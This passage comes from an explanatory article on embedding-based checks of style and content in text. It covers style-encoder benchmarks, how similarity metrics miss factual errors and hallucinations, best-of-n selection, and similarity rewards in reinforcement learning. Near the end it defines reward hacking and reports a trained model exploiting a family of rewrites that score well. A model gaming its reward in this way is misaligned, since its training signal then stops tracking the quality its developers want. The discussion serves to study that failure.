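The network must place the first two sentences close together despite their different subjects, and move the third away even though it repeats the content of the first. In half of the triplets, the third sentence instead paraphrases the second, so the network can't succeed just by separating sentences that share content. The main StyleDistance encoder was trained on an equal mixture of these triplets and the Reddit triplets used to train CISR.

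Patel and colleagues tested all three encoders on STEL-or-Content. The table gives the percentage of right choices.

| Feature | LUAR | CISR | StyleDistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or informal | 14 | 70 | 72 |
| Complex or simple | 0 | 27 | 25 |
| Digits in place of letters, as in "gr8" | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Contractions | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Emoji | 2 | 7 | 15 |

Only formality scores above 50 per cent, and only with the two encoders trained to rely less on content. In every other case, content still outweighs style most of the time. Wegmann and colleagues report a higher average for CISR, 42 per cent compared with 22 here, because nearly half of their 1,830 test items test formality, whereas Patel and colleagues weight each feature equally.

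Patel and colleagues also tested how well an encoder detects features it was not trained on. A version trained only on the synthetic sentences averaged 31 per cent when trained on all 40 features, and 22 per cent when trained on the 34 that were not in the test. The score for formality fell only from 73 to 67, perhaps because many of the remaining features tend to occur with it, but the score for contractions fell from 22 to 0. Patel and colleagues hope that an encoder can recognise more complex styles as combinations of simple features, and this result suggests that it can for some styles but not for others.

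### Forty models on 96 datasets

The benchmark STEB, which Rivera Soto and colleagues published in 2026, brings together 96 datasets and 40 models. It was overdue, because developers had each been testing their style embeddings on different data. Its main results are for English and come from five kinds of task:

- In clustering, a program sorts the embeddings into groups, and the score (V-measure) is higher the better these groups match the real authors, genres or dialects.
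- In pair classification, the score (AUC) is the chance that a pair of texts with the same label is more similar than a pair with different labels.
- In ordering, the encoder sees, for example, an informal text followed by a formal one, and has to put two other texts in the same order. In the version that counts towards the main score, it must also leave out a decoy on the same topic in an unrelated style.
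- In author search, the encoder ranks candidates by their similarity to a query. The right author earns 1 point in first place, ½ in second, ⅓ in third and so on, and the score is the average (mean reciprocal rank).
- In probing, a linear classifier tries to read features such as the number of adjectives from the embedding. Each feature has five levels.

All scores are multiplied by 100, but chance levels differ widely between tasks. Guessing scores about 0 in clustering, 50 in pair classification and 20 in probing. In an author search with 500 candidates, a random ranking would average 1.4. Rivera Soto and colleagues give no chance level for the ordering task, but filling two places from three texts allows six possible answers, so guessing would score about 17, and less for longer sequences.

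The overall score averages six numbers, because pair classification counts twice, once with all possible pairs and once with a fixed list. A model that only guessed would therefore score about 23.

| Model | Overall | Pairs from a fixed list | Ordering with a decoy | Author search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD (a version of LUAR) | 50.8 | 73.1 | 19.8 | 77.6 |
| StyleDistance | 49.3 | 66.2 | 44.0 | 49.6 |
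| DeBERTa-v3-large | 48.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 63.2 |
| CISR | 45.6 | 66.4 | 33.8 | 45.9 |
| n-gram counts | 41.5 | 64.5 | 13.7 | 51.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 40.3 | 63.9 | 14.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 34.7 | 52.8 | 23.1 | 35.2 |
| Guessing (approximate) | 23 | 50 | 17 | 1 |

The n-gram counts, a useful baseline, record how often short sequences of letters, words and parts of speech occur, and give more weight to rare ones. The general-purpose encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 does no better than these counts overall. On the ordering task it scores slightly below chance, presumably because the decoy's topic skews its similarity scores. STEB also has a second overall score, which weights the datasets according to a definition of style. Under that weighting, the same encoder gets only 5.1 on ordering with a decoy.

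No model is best at every task. LUAR-CRUD is far ahead at finding authors but barely beats guessing when a decoy shares the topic. StyleDistance does much better with such decoys but much worse at finding authors. The models' overall ranking also depends on how one weights the tasks. On STEB's second overall score, StyleDistance gets 56.1, CISR 48.6 and LUAR-CRUD 43.6.

DeBERTa-v3-large's result is surprising because the model was never trained to compare texts. Like BERT, it is a masked language model, trained to deal with missing or replaced words. All eight masked language models in STEB beat all the general-purpose encoders on style. The order was reversed for meaning, as Reimers and Gurevych found with BERT. Training an encoder for meaning seems to discard information about style that the language model had. XLM-RoBERTa is also a masked language model, and in the study of Queneau and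 Fénéon it was the only model for which style mattered more than subject in both languages.

The low score for Qwen3-Embedding-8B needs more caution. The model ranks near the top on the usual tests for general-purpose encoders, yet it does badly in STEB even where the topic should help. On an easy set of paragraph pairs in which authors differ in topic, it scored 63, while all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 87. The results for Qwen3-Embedding-8B look much like those of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small language model with no training as an encoder. Perhaps the benchmark did not run Qwen3-Embedding-8B in the way its developers intended. The scores of the other eight general-purpose encoders, all between 40 and 42, are better evidence.

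The three difficulty grades of paragraph pairs separate topic from style more clearly than the overall scores do. In the hard grade, the topic gives no clue to the author. Random guessing would score 50 in every column.

| Encoder | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 87 | 66 | 44 |
| LUAR-CRUD | 87 | 76 | 61 |
| StyleDistance | 76 | 69 | 62 |
| CISR | 79 | 71 | 66 |

A general-purpose encoder appears as good as LUAR on easy pairs but does slightly worse than chance on hard ones. A developer who tests a style check by comparing Twain's river stories with another author's office memos would see only the first result. The best score on hard pairs, CISR's 66, is better than chance, but CISR would still make many errors in a pass-or-fail check.

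Some of StyleDistance's lead comes from overlap between training and test data. Its training included one of the seven datasets on linguistic features and two of the eleven ordering datasets. Without those datasets, its lead over CISR on the second score for ordering shrinks from 12 points to about 2, although Rivera Soto and colleagues say the ranking of the top models stays the same. They also helped create several of the encoders and tests in the benchmark, including LUAR, CISR and STEL. Of the 96 datasets, 58 concern authorship, including the detection of machine-written text, so the main score reflects how well an encoder tells writers apart more than how well it detects qualities such as politeness or formality.

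The method of handling long texts can also change the results. On a set of texts in Dutch, Greek and Spanish, StyleDistance scored 72 when Rivera Soto and colleagues split each text into pieces and averaged the embeddings. When they instead cut each text off at the encoder's input limit, StyleDistance scored 58 and fell from first to fourth among five encoders.

### Finding one author among a hundred

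Rivera Soto and colleagues also compared LUAR-CRUD with GPT-5.2, a language model from 2025. They took Amazon reviews by 100 authors and made two collections of 16 sentences per author. For each author's first collection, each model ranked all 100 second collections by how likely they were to have the same author.

| | LUAR-CRUD | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right author ranked first | 83% | 59% |
| Right author in the first eight | 95% | 69% |
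| Computation, in trillions of operations | about 32 | far more than 24,000 |
| Cost of using the model | none | 22 dollars |

On these figures, GPT-5.2 needs at least 750 times as much computation, assuming that it uses only a billion parameters at a time, which is a deliberately low estimate. An appendix puts the ratio at 500 or more. GPT-5.2 has to reread all 100 candidates for every query.

The comparison of accuracy is less even-handed. GPT-5.2 was instructed to judge only the writing style, not the topic. LUAR-CRUD could use topic too, which may have helped it, since people who review fishing tackle once may well review it again. GPT-5.2 also had to rank 100 candidates in a single reply, with a prompt adapted from a different task. The result is good evidence for using an embedding to search a large collection for an author, but it doesn't show that embeddings are better than a language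 model at comparing two texts.

The search is also very different from checking whether a story is "in the style of Mark Twain". It needed no threshold, because the right author was always among the candidates. A style check does need one, because it has to accept or reject a single text. LUAR is also trained to move texts by different people apart, and Twain didn't write the story being checked. Even a good imitation could therefore score lower than it deserves, while a plain story about a steamboat could score well because of its subject.

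STEB comes closest to testing named styles, with a collection that includes James Joyce, Shakespeare, the Bible and tweets. The results for this collection are part of an average for genre, which is 56 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 69 for the best style embedding, STAR. These original texts differ in subject and period as well as style, so they are easier to tell apart than Twain's writing and a modern imitation of it.

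A developer who still wants to check for a named style needs example passages as a reference rather than a descriptor, because a style embedding of the words "Mark Twain" represents the style of that two-word phrase. As with a tone axis, the passages should cover varied subjects, and passages by other writers on the same subjects are useful for contrast.

### Systems that write like their user

"Write like me" systems are designed to produce emails, reviews or posts in a particular user's style. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual ways of scoring these systems on 636 cases. Each case has a reference text by a real author and two candidates, and the scoring method has to pick the candidate whose style is closer to the reference. The cases test only style, not whether a text has the right content.

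The test had three settings. In the first, one candidate is by the same author and the other is by someone else and of a different kind, such as song lyrics instead of an email. In the second, both candidates are of the same kind but by different authors. In the third, a language model wrote both candidates from the same request but was given a sample of the author's writing for only one of them, and that one counts as the right answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers, which would be 50% by guessing.

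| Method | Different kind of text | Same kind, different author | Written with or without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 86.9 | 70.0 | 63.1 |
| CISR | 91.0 | 67.0 | 55.8 |
| StyleDistance | 92.6 | 66.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1 | 80.7 | 67.8 |

BLEU counts the words and short phrases that two texts share. It did slightly better than the style embeddings in the second setting and clearly better in the third, which matters most to a developer of such a system. In the third setting, StyleDistance gave the right candidate a cosine only 0.01 higher on average than the wrong one, compared with 0.19 in the first.

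The scores in the third setting may understate how good the methods are, because the scoring relies on the assumption that the candidate written with a sample is closer to the author's style. Jangra and colleagues read some of the texts and found that the language model often failed to reproduce features such as ellipses, unusual capitals and slang. In those cases, there was little difference in style to detect.

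GPT-4.1 was the best single method in all three settings, but not every language model makes a good judge. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was right only 28 per cent of the time on average, partly because it could answer "both" or "none". When the instructions required a choice between the two texts, it got 51 per cent, which is no better than guessing. (This second figure comes from a slightly smaller set of cases.)

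Jangra and colleagues recommend combining methods. Their best combination, a weighted vote of GPT-4.1, StyleDistance, BLEU and another word-overlap measure, averaged 82.1 per cent over the three settings. GPT-4.1 alone averaged 81.5, and the difference may be due to chance because they report the best of several combinations. Combining methods helps more when there is no language-model judge. A vote of the two style embeddings and two word-overlap measures reached 78.0, compared with 73.3 for BLEU, the best single method without such a judge.

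Short texts were the hardest. The study's Reddit posts averaged 38 words, and in the third setting even the best combination was right only 54 per cent of the time on them. A 100-word story is longer but still contains little evidence of style.

All these percentages measure how often a method identifies the text with the right origin, not how often it agrees with readers. In a small separate study by Jangra and colleagues, people comparing texts agreed with each other 64 per cent of the time about style and 78 per cent about content.

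## Can similarity tell whether the content is still correct?

A text can have the right tone and style and still get the facts wrong. Jangra and colleagues' test of "write like me" systems looked only at style, so an email with the wrong meeting time could have won. The danger is clearest in style transfer, where a model has to rewrite a text in a new style without changing its content. *Don't Lose the Message While Paraphrasing* studies formal and informal versions of requests such as pizza orders, where a rewrite is useless if it gets the pizza, address or delivery time wrong.

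Developers often check content with the same kind of score they use for tone and style. They embed the original and the rewrite, and take a high cosine similarity as a sign that the rewrite kept the content.

### One score for two demands

Suppose a ferry company wants a formal version of the message "ferry's off till 3 cos of the storm". An invented encoder gives each text three numbers, for the subject (ferries and storms), for formality, and for the time of the next sailing. The original is at (4, −2, 1), and a wrong time turns the last number into −1. All the vectors have squared length 21, so the cosines with the original are

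unchanged copy: 21 / 21 = 1

informal, wrong time: (16 + 4 − 1) / 21 = 0.90

formal, right time: (16 − 4 + 1) / 21 = 0.62

formal, wrong time: (16 − 4 − 1) / 21 = 0.52.

The correct formal rewrite, which is what the company asked for, ranks third. The check lowers its score for the requested change in formality, so it ranks below an informal message that tells passengers to be at the quay at the wrong time. If s is the number for formality and d is the number for time, the correct formal version scores higher than the informal one with the wrong time only if d² is greater than s².

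An encoder that ignored formality would rank the texts correctly, but the margin would still be small. Without the second number, the wrong time lowers the cosine from 1 to 15/17, or about 0.88. In a longer message, the time would make up less of the embedding, so the drop would be smaller.

### What people count as the same content

The line between content and style is unclear. In *Style-transfer and Paraphrase*, Yamshchikov, Shibaev and colleagues (2020) had more than 300 English speakers rate how similar two sentences were in meaning, from 1 to 5. At least three people rated each of 14,000 pairs. Formal and informal versions of a sentence averaged 3.83, the highest of all the collections. Restaurant reviews rewritten to give the opposite verdict averaged 2.68, closer to the 2.14 for random pairs of reviews, so these raters treated the verdict as part of the meaning.

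BERTScore averaged 0.92 for both kinds of rewrite and 0.85 for random reviews. The averages distinguished the rewrites from random reviews, but they didn't show that half of the rewrites had reversed the verdict. A developer who asks for a more positive review therefore has to decide what should stay the same (perhaps the dishes and the waiting time) before any score can measure whether it did.

None of the 13 measures in the study ordered the collections as people did. Many still correlated highly with the ratings, such as BERTScore at 0.89, but the test was easy because half of the collections consisted of random sentence pairs. A measure could reach a high correlation just by giving unrelated sentences low scores.

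The cosine of older word vectors did worst, at 0.46 and 0.52 for two sets of vectors, and Yamshchikov and colleagues advise against using it for rewrites. Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion, that the trouble lies in comparing different collections of text. Within each collection, matching pairs were closer than random ones on average, but the paraphrases in one collection had an average cosine distance of 0.29, while random pairs of Bible verses had 0.10. This is the baseline problem again, and a separate threshold for each kind of text would avoid much of it.

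### Why similarity used to look good

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *Mind the Style Gap*, suspected that the usual test data made similarity measures look better than they are. Most of these data are rewrites produced by existing style-transfer systems. People rate how well each rewrite keeps the original content, and researchers check whether a measure's scores rise and fall with the ratings.

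They built a new set of 500 rewrites that varied widely in how much content they preserved. Of these, 400 are synthetic, with 100 each making a text more formal, polite, persuasive or catchy. The other 100 were made by hand and change a text's sentiment or remove toxic language. Annotators rated content preservation and style change separately from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). In each of the six groups, at least 88 per cent of the rewrites scored 3 or more for style, so most changed the style acceptably, whether or not they preserved the content.

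The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the human ratings of content when the method compares the rewrite with the original. The first column is an average over five older datasets.

| Method | Output of existing systems | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared words and phrases) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Cosine of embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT (a trained metric) | 0.68 | 0.29 |
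| LogProb, with a model of 8 billion parameters | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B as judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

On the older data, BERTScore looks like the best choice and the language-model judge has no advantage. On the new data, we can't use the cosine to tell whether the content survived. For the 50 sentiment rewrites, its correlation with human ratings of faithfulness was −0.50, so rewrites rated more faithful tended to get lower scores. This may be because reversing a review faithfully requires replacing the words that express the reviewer's opinion, although 50 examples are too few to be sure.

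Pauli and colleagues think that in the older data, successful rewrites happen to be very similar to the original and bad ones are not. A system that changes only two words keeps the content, while a poor system loses both the wording and the content. Similarity and correctness then rise and fall together, so either can be used to estimate the other. Rewrites by people have the opposite limitation, because they seldom contain serious mistakes. On those, the cosine had a correlation of 0.46 and the judge 0.59.

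Their own method, LogProb, takes the requested style into account. It uses the probabilities that a small language model computes instead of asking the model for a written verdict. It agreed with human judgments better than the verdicts of a model of about the same size did. But its correlation with human judgments was close to zero on the sentiment rewrites, and the much larger Llama model did better on every type of rewrite in the new set.

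The new set was designed to separate content from similarity, so these correlations don't measure how often a rewriting system makes errors that similarity would miss. Most of the examples are also synthetic. But the reversal between the two columns is too large for these details to explain, and a smaller piece of evidence supports it. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) looked at changing sentiment and removing toxic language in English, Hindi and Bengali, and found newer metrics and language-model judges more informative than the commonly used measures. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) reported that few people had checked those measures.

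### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers can also test a metric by damaging good texts in known ways. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, did this with summaries, translations and paragraphs from Wikipedia. They cut off endings, removed articles and prepositions, switched sentences, names or verbs, and negated statements. A metric passed a test if its average score fell as the damage increased. Most metrics passed most tests. Some of the failures are now out of date, but two concern measures still in use.

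In a test of MAUVE, which compares whole collections of texts, He and colleagues replaced ten tokens in every paragraph with random ones, about 4 per cent of the text. The score depended heavily on where the errors were.

| Position of the ten random tokens | MAUVE with GPT-2 | MAUVE with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

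MAUVE represents each text by a language model's vector for the last token. The model is usually GPT-2, whose vector depends mainly on the words just before that token, so nonsense at the start of a paragraph barely affects it. With RoBERTa, MAUVE detected the nonsense wherever it appeared. But with either model, the score was not in proportion to the damage, and a fall from 0.97 to 0.04 shows only that something is wrong.

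MAUVE also failed with both models when all but the last sentence of a paragraph were shuffled. It passed with a third model, ELECTRA, possibly because ELECTRA is trained to spot words that don't belong in a text. The drawback is that MAUVE with ELECTRA penalized missing articles and prepositions more heavily than other metrics did.

BERTScore failed when the ends of summaries were missing. Its final score combines precision P and recall R. Suppose a complete summary has P = R = 0.6, and so a final score of 0.6. Without its ending, the summary covers less of the reference, and R falls to 0.525. If the opening sentences match the reference better than the ending did, P rises, say to 0.7. The final score is then

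2 · 0.7 · 0.525 / (0.7 + 0.525) = 0.6,

and the loss has disappeared. He and colleagues saw this pattern in news summaries, probably because different summaries of an article resemble each other most at the beginning. They recommend reporting all three numbers or giving recall more weight. Recall alone has its own weakness. When they submitted the entire article as its own summary, recall rose from 0.27 to 0.33, while the combined score fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

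BERTScore did pass the tests closest to factual correctness, which used switched names and negated sentences. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests compared each text with a damaged copy of itself, and changing some words will usually make a copy match the reference slightly less well. In practice, a checker has to choose between a correct text in new words and an incorrect one in familiar words, as in the ferry example. A small fall in the average score across many texts also doesn't mean that a threshold can pick out the incorrect ones.

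Fluent errors were harder for at least one metric to detect. He et al. used RoBERTa to replace words in translations, one at a time, with others that fitted the sentence. "A security service monitors the curfew" became "The security force enforced the laws", and COMET-QE, which compares a translation with the text in the original language, gave the second version a slightly higher score. It rated another damaged sentence, in which the state government had become the federal government, 19 per cent higher than the correct one. He et al. chose these examples to illustrate the failure, but COMET-QE's average score also failed the test.

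The workarounds addressed particular causes, such as the choice of model behind MAUVE, but they did not make similarity a test of facts. Three years later, BERTScore was still almost uncorrelated with content preservation on Pauli and colleagues' data.

### Fabricated answers that stay close to the source

The most direct test of correctness comes from question answering. Many systems look up documents and have a language model write an answer from them, but the model sometimes adds or changes facts. Rejecting answers that are too unlike the documents would be a check that takes little compute. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) measured how well this works.

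The check gives each answer a suspicion score, which is higher the less the documents appear to support it. The score is the average of three parts:

- 1 minus the highest cosine between the answer and any of the documents, using the encoder BGE-base
- 1 minus the probability that the documents imply the answer's least supported sentence, according to a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another
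- the share of the answer's main words that have no similar word in the documents (a similarity of at least 0.3).

For each dataset, Sinha used fabricated answers to set a threshold that would catch about 95 per cent of new fabrications, and then counted how many faithful answers it also rejected.

| Source of the fabricated answers | Fabricated answers caught | Faithful answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
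| Real answers swapped between questions (Natural Questions) | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-3 biographies (WikiBio) | 97% | 50% |
| Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 (RAGTruth) | 95% | 88% |
| ChatGPT (HaluEval) | 95% | 100% |

The check detects swapped answers almost perfectly, even though Sinha took each wrong answer from another question in the same subject area to make the task harder than spotting complete nonsense. The average suspicion score was 0.49 for swapped answers and 0.11 for faithful ones, and the two groups' scores did not overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for fabricated answers and 0.30 for faithful ones, a difference of about a quarter of the normal spread within each group. To catch 95 per cent of the fabrications there, the threshold had to drop from 0.47 to 0.06, and at that level the check also flagged every faithful answer.

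Sinha read 30 examples from HaluEval and classed 87 per cent as subtle rewordings or plausible inferences that introduced an error, such as crediting a claim to the wrong person. Such answers share the subject, vocabulary and style of a faithful answer. In the WikiBio examples, 73 per cent of the errors were invented facts, such as awards, that were not in the source.

A stronger encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, also rejected every faithful answer in HaluEval. When Sinha used each of the score's three parts alone, two rejected all of them and the third, which compares single words, rejected 98 per cent. A reranker, which reads the answer and the document together, rejected 99 per cent.

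A target of 95 per cent is strict, and accepting more misses might reduce false rejections. The next table shows the results on HaluEval with looser thresholds. The last row is for GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that read the document and the answer and replied with one word, "faithful" or "hallucination".

| Check | Fabricated answers caught | Faithful answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score, strict threshold | 94% | 100% |
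| Combined score, looser | 91% | 99.5% |
| Combined score, looser still | 81% | 90% |
| Combined score, same catch rate as the judge (estimate) | 67% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67% | 7% |

Sinha's score rejected 81 per cent of the fabricated answers and 90 per cent of the faithful ones, so it did worse than rejecting 81 per cent of all answers at random. The answers that stayed closest to their document were more likely to be fabricated, perhaps because a wrong answer can repeat a whole phrase from the source with one name changed.

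GPT-4o-mini's results show that the text contained enough information to judge many of these answers. Judging 200 answers cost about two cents. But the model missed a third of the fabrications, so Sinha overstates its accuracy by calling it the "gold standard" in a heading. A combination of two models that judge whether the document implies the answer also beat chance. It caught 93 per cent of the fabrications but rejected 57 per cent of the faithful answers. That is too many for most uses, though we would have to compare the two methods at the same catch rate to say whether it is worse than GPT-4o-mini.

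### How far to trust this result

*The Semantic Illusion* is a single-author preprint, and parts of it need correcting. Its average scores are higher for fabricated answers in both WikiBio (0.16 against 0.07) and HaluEval (0.33 against 0.30), but Sinha says that the direction of the score reverses between the two datasets and builds a theory of two types of error on this. The judge's false rejection rate appears as 7 per cent in most places and 11 per cent in an appendix, but the difference matters little next to 78 per cent.

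Some of the percentages are also based on few answers. The RAGTruth figure comes from 65 faithful answers, and Sinha gives a range of 77 to 94 per cent for it. WikiBio has 238 texts, of which 92 per cent contain errors, so the 50 per cent figure comes from at most about 19 faithful ones. The check is 91.6 per cent accurate on WikiBio, which is no better than rejecting every text.

Sinha's most worrying claim is that similarity checks will get worse as language models get better, because better models' mistakes are more plausible. It's a reasonable guess, and the contrast between GPT-3 and ChatGPT fits it. The RAGTruth results add little support, because the false rejection rate was about the same for OpenAI's models (89 per cent) as for the weaker Llama 2 (86 per cent). All the models that wrote the answers are now old, so the study can't show what happens with current ones.

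Sinha notes that HALT-RAG, the published system on which the two-model combination is based, achieved strong results across several tasks. Sinha tested an imitation of it on one dataset, so the 57 per cent may partly reflect the imitation rather than the original system. But HALT-RAG judges whether one text implies another, so its success would not show that plain cosine similarity can tell whether content is correct.

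I put more weight on the contrast between swapped answers and subtle errors than on any single percentage, because Pauli and colleagues found the same contrast with other texts, other metrics and human ratings. Cao's work on negation is also consistent with it.

### Errors that stay on the subject

Testing a content check with random texts or swapped answers shows only that it can recognise a change of subject. This is useful because a rewrite that changes the subject is certainly wrong, and an embedding can catch it with very little compute. But these tests don't show whether the check can catch wrong times, names and amounts, which are the errors a fluent model is more likely to make.

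The ferry company could run a better test by writing two new versions of each of a few dozen real messages. The first version would keep every fact but change as much of the wording as the new style requires, while the second would change one fact and stay close to the original wording. If the first version doesn't usually score higher than the second, no threshold will make the score a useful check on content.

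Sinha suggests using embeddings as a first filter and sending only the suspicious answers to a language model. Whether this saves any work depends on the type of error. With swapped answers, the filter would pass all the faithful answers and send the model only the swapped ones. On HaluEval, at the strict threshold, it would send the model every faithful answer and nearly every fabricated one, and the few answers it passed would all be fabricated.

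A program can check some facts without a similarity score. The dialogues in *Don't Lose the Message While Paraphrasing* come with a list of the details that a rewrite has to keep, and a program can look for each of them in the new text. For the pizza order, it would search for the type of pizza, the address and the time. It would need to treat "7.30" and "half past seven" as the same time.

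## What happens when text is selected, trained or written to raise the score?

In most of the studies so far, nobody had tried to raise the score. But developers also use scores to select texts and train models. They can have a language model write 16 sea stories and keep the one with the highest score, or use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Both methods favour texts whose scores are too high, so errors that hardly matter in an ordinary check can decide the result.

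### Picking the best of several texts

Suppose each candidate story has a true quality Q, such as the average rating that many readers would give it, and a similarity score S. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages. If they are jointly normal with correlation r, we can write

Q = rS + √(1 − r²) · Z,

where Z is random noise that has nothing to do with S. Picking the story with the highest S raises the first term but leaves Z at its average of zero. The expected gain in quality is therefore

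r × (expected highest value among n draws from a normal distribution).

The highest score among 16 stories is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.5, the chosen story is on average 0.88 standard deviations better than a random one, and a story that good is better than about 81 per cent of all candidates.

| Candidates | Expected score of the chosen text | Gain in quality, r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
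|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 1.59 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 1.17 | 2.11 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 1.62 | 2.92 |

A score that correlates with quality at r = 0.5 is quite useful for choosing among 16 stories, though it would make many errors as a pass-or-fail check. However, the chosen story's score overstates the improvement, because the score rises by twice as many standard deviations as the quality does. Each additional candidate also helps less. Going from 16 to 64 stories improves quality by only a further 0.29 standard deviations.

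### How the gain can vanish

The calculation assumes that the errors are normal too. Real errors may have heavy tails, with very large errors much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the score equals the true quality for 99 stories in 100. In the remaining one, an irrelevant feature adds a large bonus to the score, and these bonuses vary in size far more than quality does. Whenever any candidate has a bonus, the one with the largest bonus is selected, and its quality is only average. The chance that none of n candidates has a bonus is 0.99ⁿ, so the expected gain is 0.99ⁿ times the expected highest value.

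| Candidates | Chance that none has a bonus | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 0.99 |
| 16 | 85% | 1.50 |
| 64 | 53% | 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.00 |

The gain from choosing the highest-scoring story peaks at around two dozen candidates and then falls. With 1,000 candidates, the developer does no better than choosing at random, even though the top score is higher than with fewer candidates.

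Smoothly distributed errors can have the same effect. Suppose a text's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its quality, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and E is an independent error. If E has the same distribution as Q, the expected quality of a text with score s is s/2, so texts with higher scores are better on average. If the probability density of a large error x instead falls only in proportion to 1/x⁴, the expected quality at high scores is about 4/s. It drops from 0.4 at a score of 10 to 0.1 at a score of 40, because an extreme score is much more likely to come from an extreme error than from extreme quality.

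Although a cosine can't exceed 1, an error can still decide which candidate is chosen if it is large compared with the usual differences between candidates. If their cosines typically differ by 0.02, an accidental increase of 0.1 is enough. Such errors are more likely in an anisotropic encoder, where a few dimensions dominate the dot product.

The correlation r can also shrink. Suppose a story's quality is the sum of how well it fits the theme, T, and how well it fits the mood, M, while the score registers only the theme plus some noise:

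Q = T + M and S = T + E.

Let M and E have a standard deviation of 1 and T a standard deviation of t, all independent of each other. The correlation between Q and S is then

r = t² / (t² + 1).

If the candidates vary as much in theme as in mood, t = 1 and r = 0.5. If they vary half as much in theme as in mood, r = 0.2, and the gain from picking the best of 16 drops from 0.88 to 0.35 standard deviations. If every candidate is equally on topic, r = 0 and choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. Real encoders register mood to some extent, so r won't fall that far. But a current language model asked for a sea story will nearly always write one, so developers need to measure r on that model's own stories. Measuring it on a mixture of sea stories and office memos would make r look much too high, just as Sinha's check looked nearly perfect on answers swapped between questions.

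### From selection to training

Selection can only find texts the model would have written anyway. Training changes what the model writes, so texts that were once rare can become its normal output. A correlation measured before training may no longer hold afterwards.

Several of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. The model writes a group of replies to each prompt, and the standard version gives each reply an advantage:

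advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. An encoder that gives every text a high baseline score does no harm here, because subtracting the average removes the baseline. But dividing by the spread of the scores enlarges small differences. Cosines of 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803 give the same advantages as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If all the replies are on topic and the remaining differences are mostly noise, that noise affects training as strongly as real differences would.

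Reward hacking has a simple formal definition. Let R(π) be the average reward for texts by model π, and Q(π) their average true quality. Training that turns model π₀ into model π₁ is reward hacking if

R(π₁) > R(π₀) but Q(π₁) ≤ Q(π₀).

A rising reward is consistent with both success and reward hacking, so distinguishing them requires a separate measure of quality. If quality rises too, but by less than the reward suggests, the reward is an imperfect but useful proxy. If the reward doesn't rise, the training failed for a reason other than reward hacking.

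### Partial credit for a weak model

With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that never gets an answer exactly right always earns 0, which gives training no signal. A similarity score gives partial credit for close answers. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (Plashchinsky, 2025) compared the two kinds of reward on five tasks.

A stronger model, gpt-4o-mini, wrote a reference answer to each prompt. Small GPT-2 models, with 124 or 774 million parameters, then tried to match it. Their reward was

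max(0, cos)^α,

where cos is the cosine between the embeddings of the two answers. The exponent α is at least 1, and a larger α gives more weight to close matches. In the comparison runs, a correct answer earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. Each run consisted of 100,000 replies.

The all-or-nothing reward stayed at or near zero on every task. The similarity reward rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 for naming a word's opposite, 0.35 to 0.5 for naming a word's category, 0.6 to 0.8 for copying a text exactly, and about 0.4 for turning a positive sentence into a negative one. It also rose for naming the colour made by mixing two others.

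These results show that partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from, but they don't show how well it learned the tasks. Plashchinsky plots the reward and two measures of how the model's behaviour changed, but not the number of correct answers. A perfect copy has a cosine of 1 and earns the full reward, so an average of 0.6 to 0.8 means that some copies contained mistakes. Opposites often have similar vectors, so a model that answers "hot" instead of "cold" may still earn much of the reward. On the sentence task, the model soon settled on an almost fixed way of rewriting. Plashchinsky describes this as exploiting a family of rewrites that score well, and acknowledges that generic replies can earn high rewards. The program that gave the all-or-nothing reward could have counted both models' correct answers.

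### A model that learns to write like Twain

General-purpose encoders measure style poorly, so Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, first trained one to compare style. They used about 100,000 pairs of passages from 978 books by 489 authors. Both passages in a pair came from books in the same subject category, so that subject matter revealed less about who wrote them. Before this training, the average cosine similarity was about 0.06 higher for passages by the same author than for passages by different authors, though an appendix gives a difference of about 0.02. After training, the difference was 0.41 in the main results.

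They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write stories of 1,200 to 1,500 words in the style of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. The encoder's similarity score made up 60 per cent of the reward, and a language-model judge's rating of the story's quality made up 30 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent came from an exact rule about the length and the closing words "THE END".

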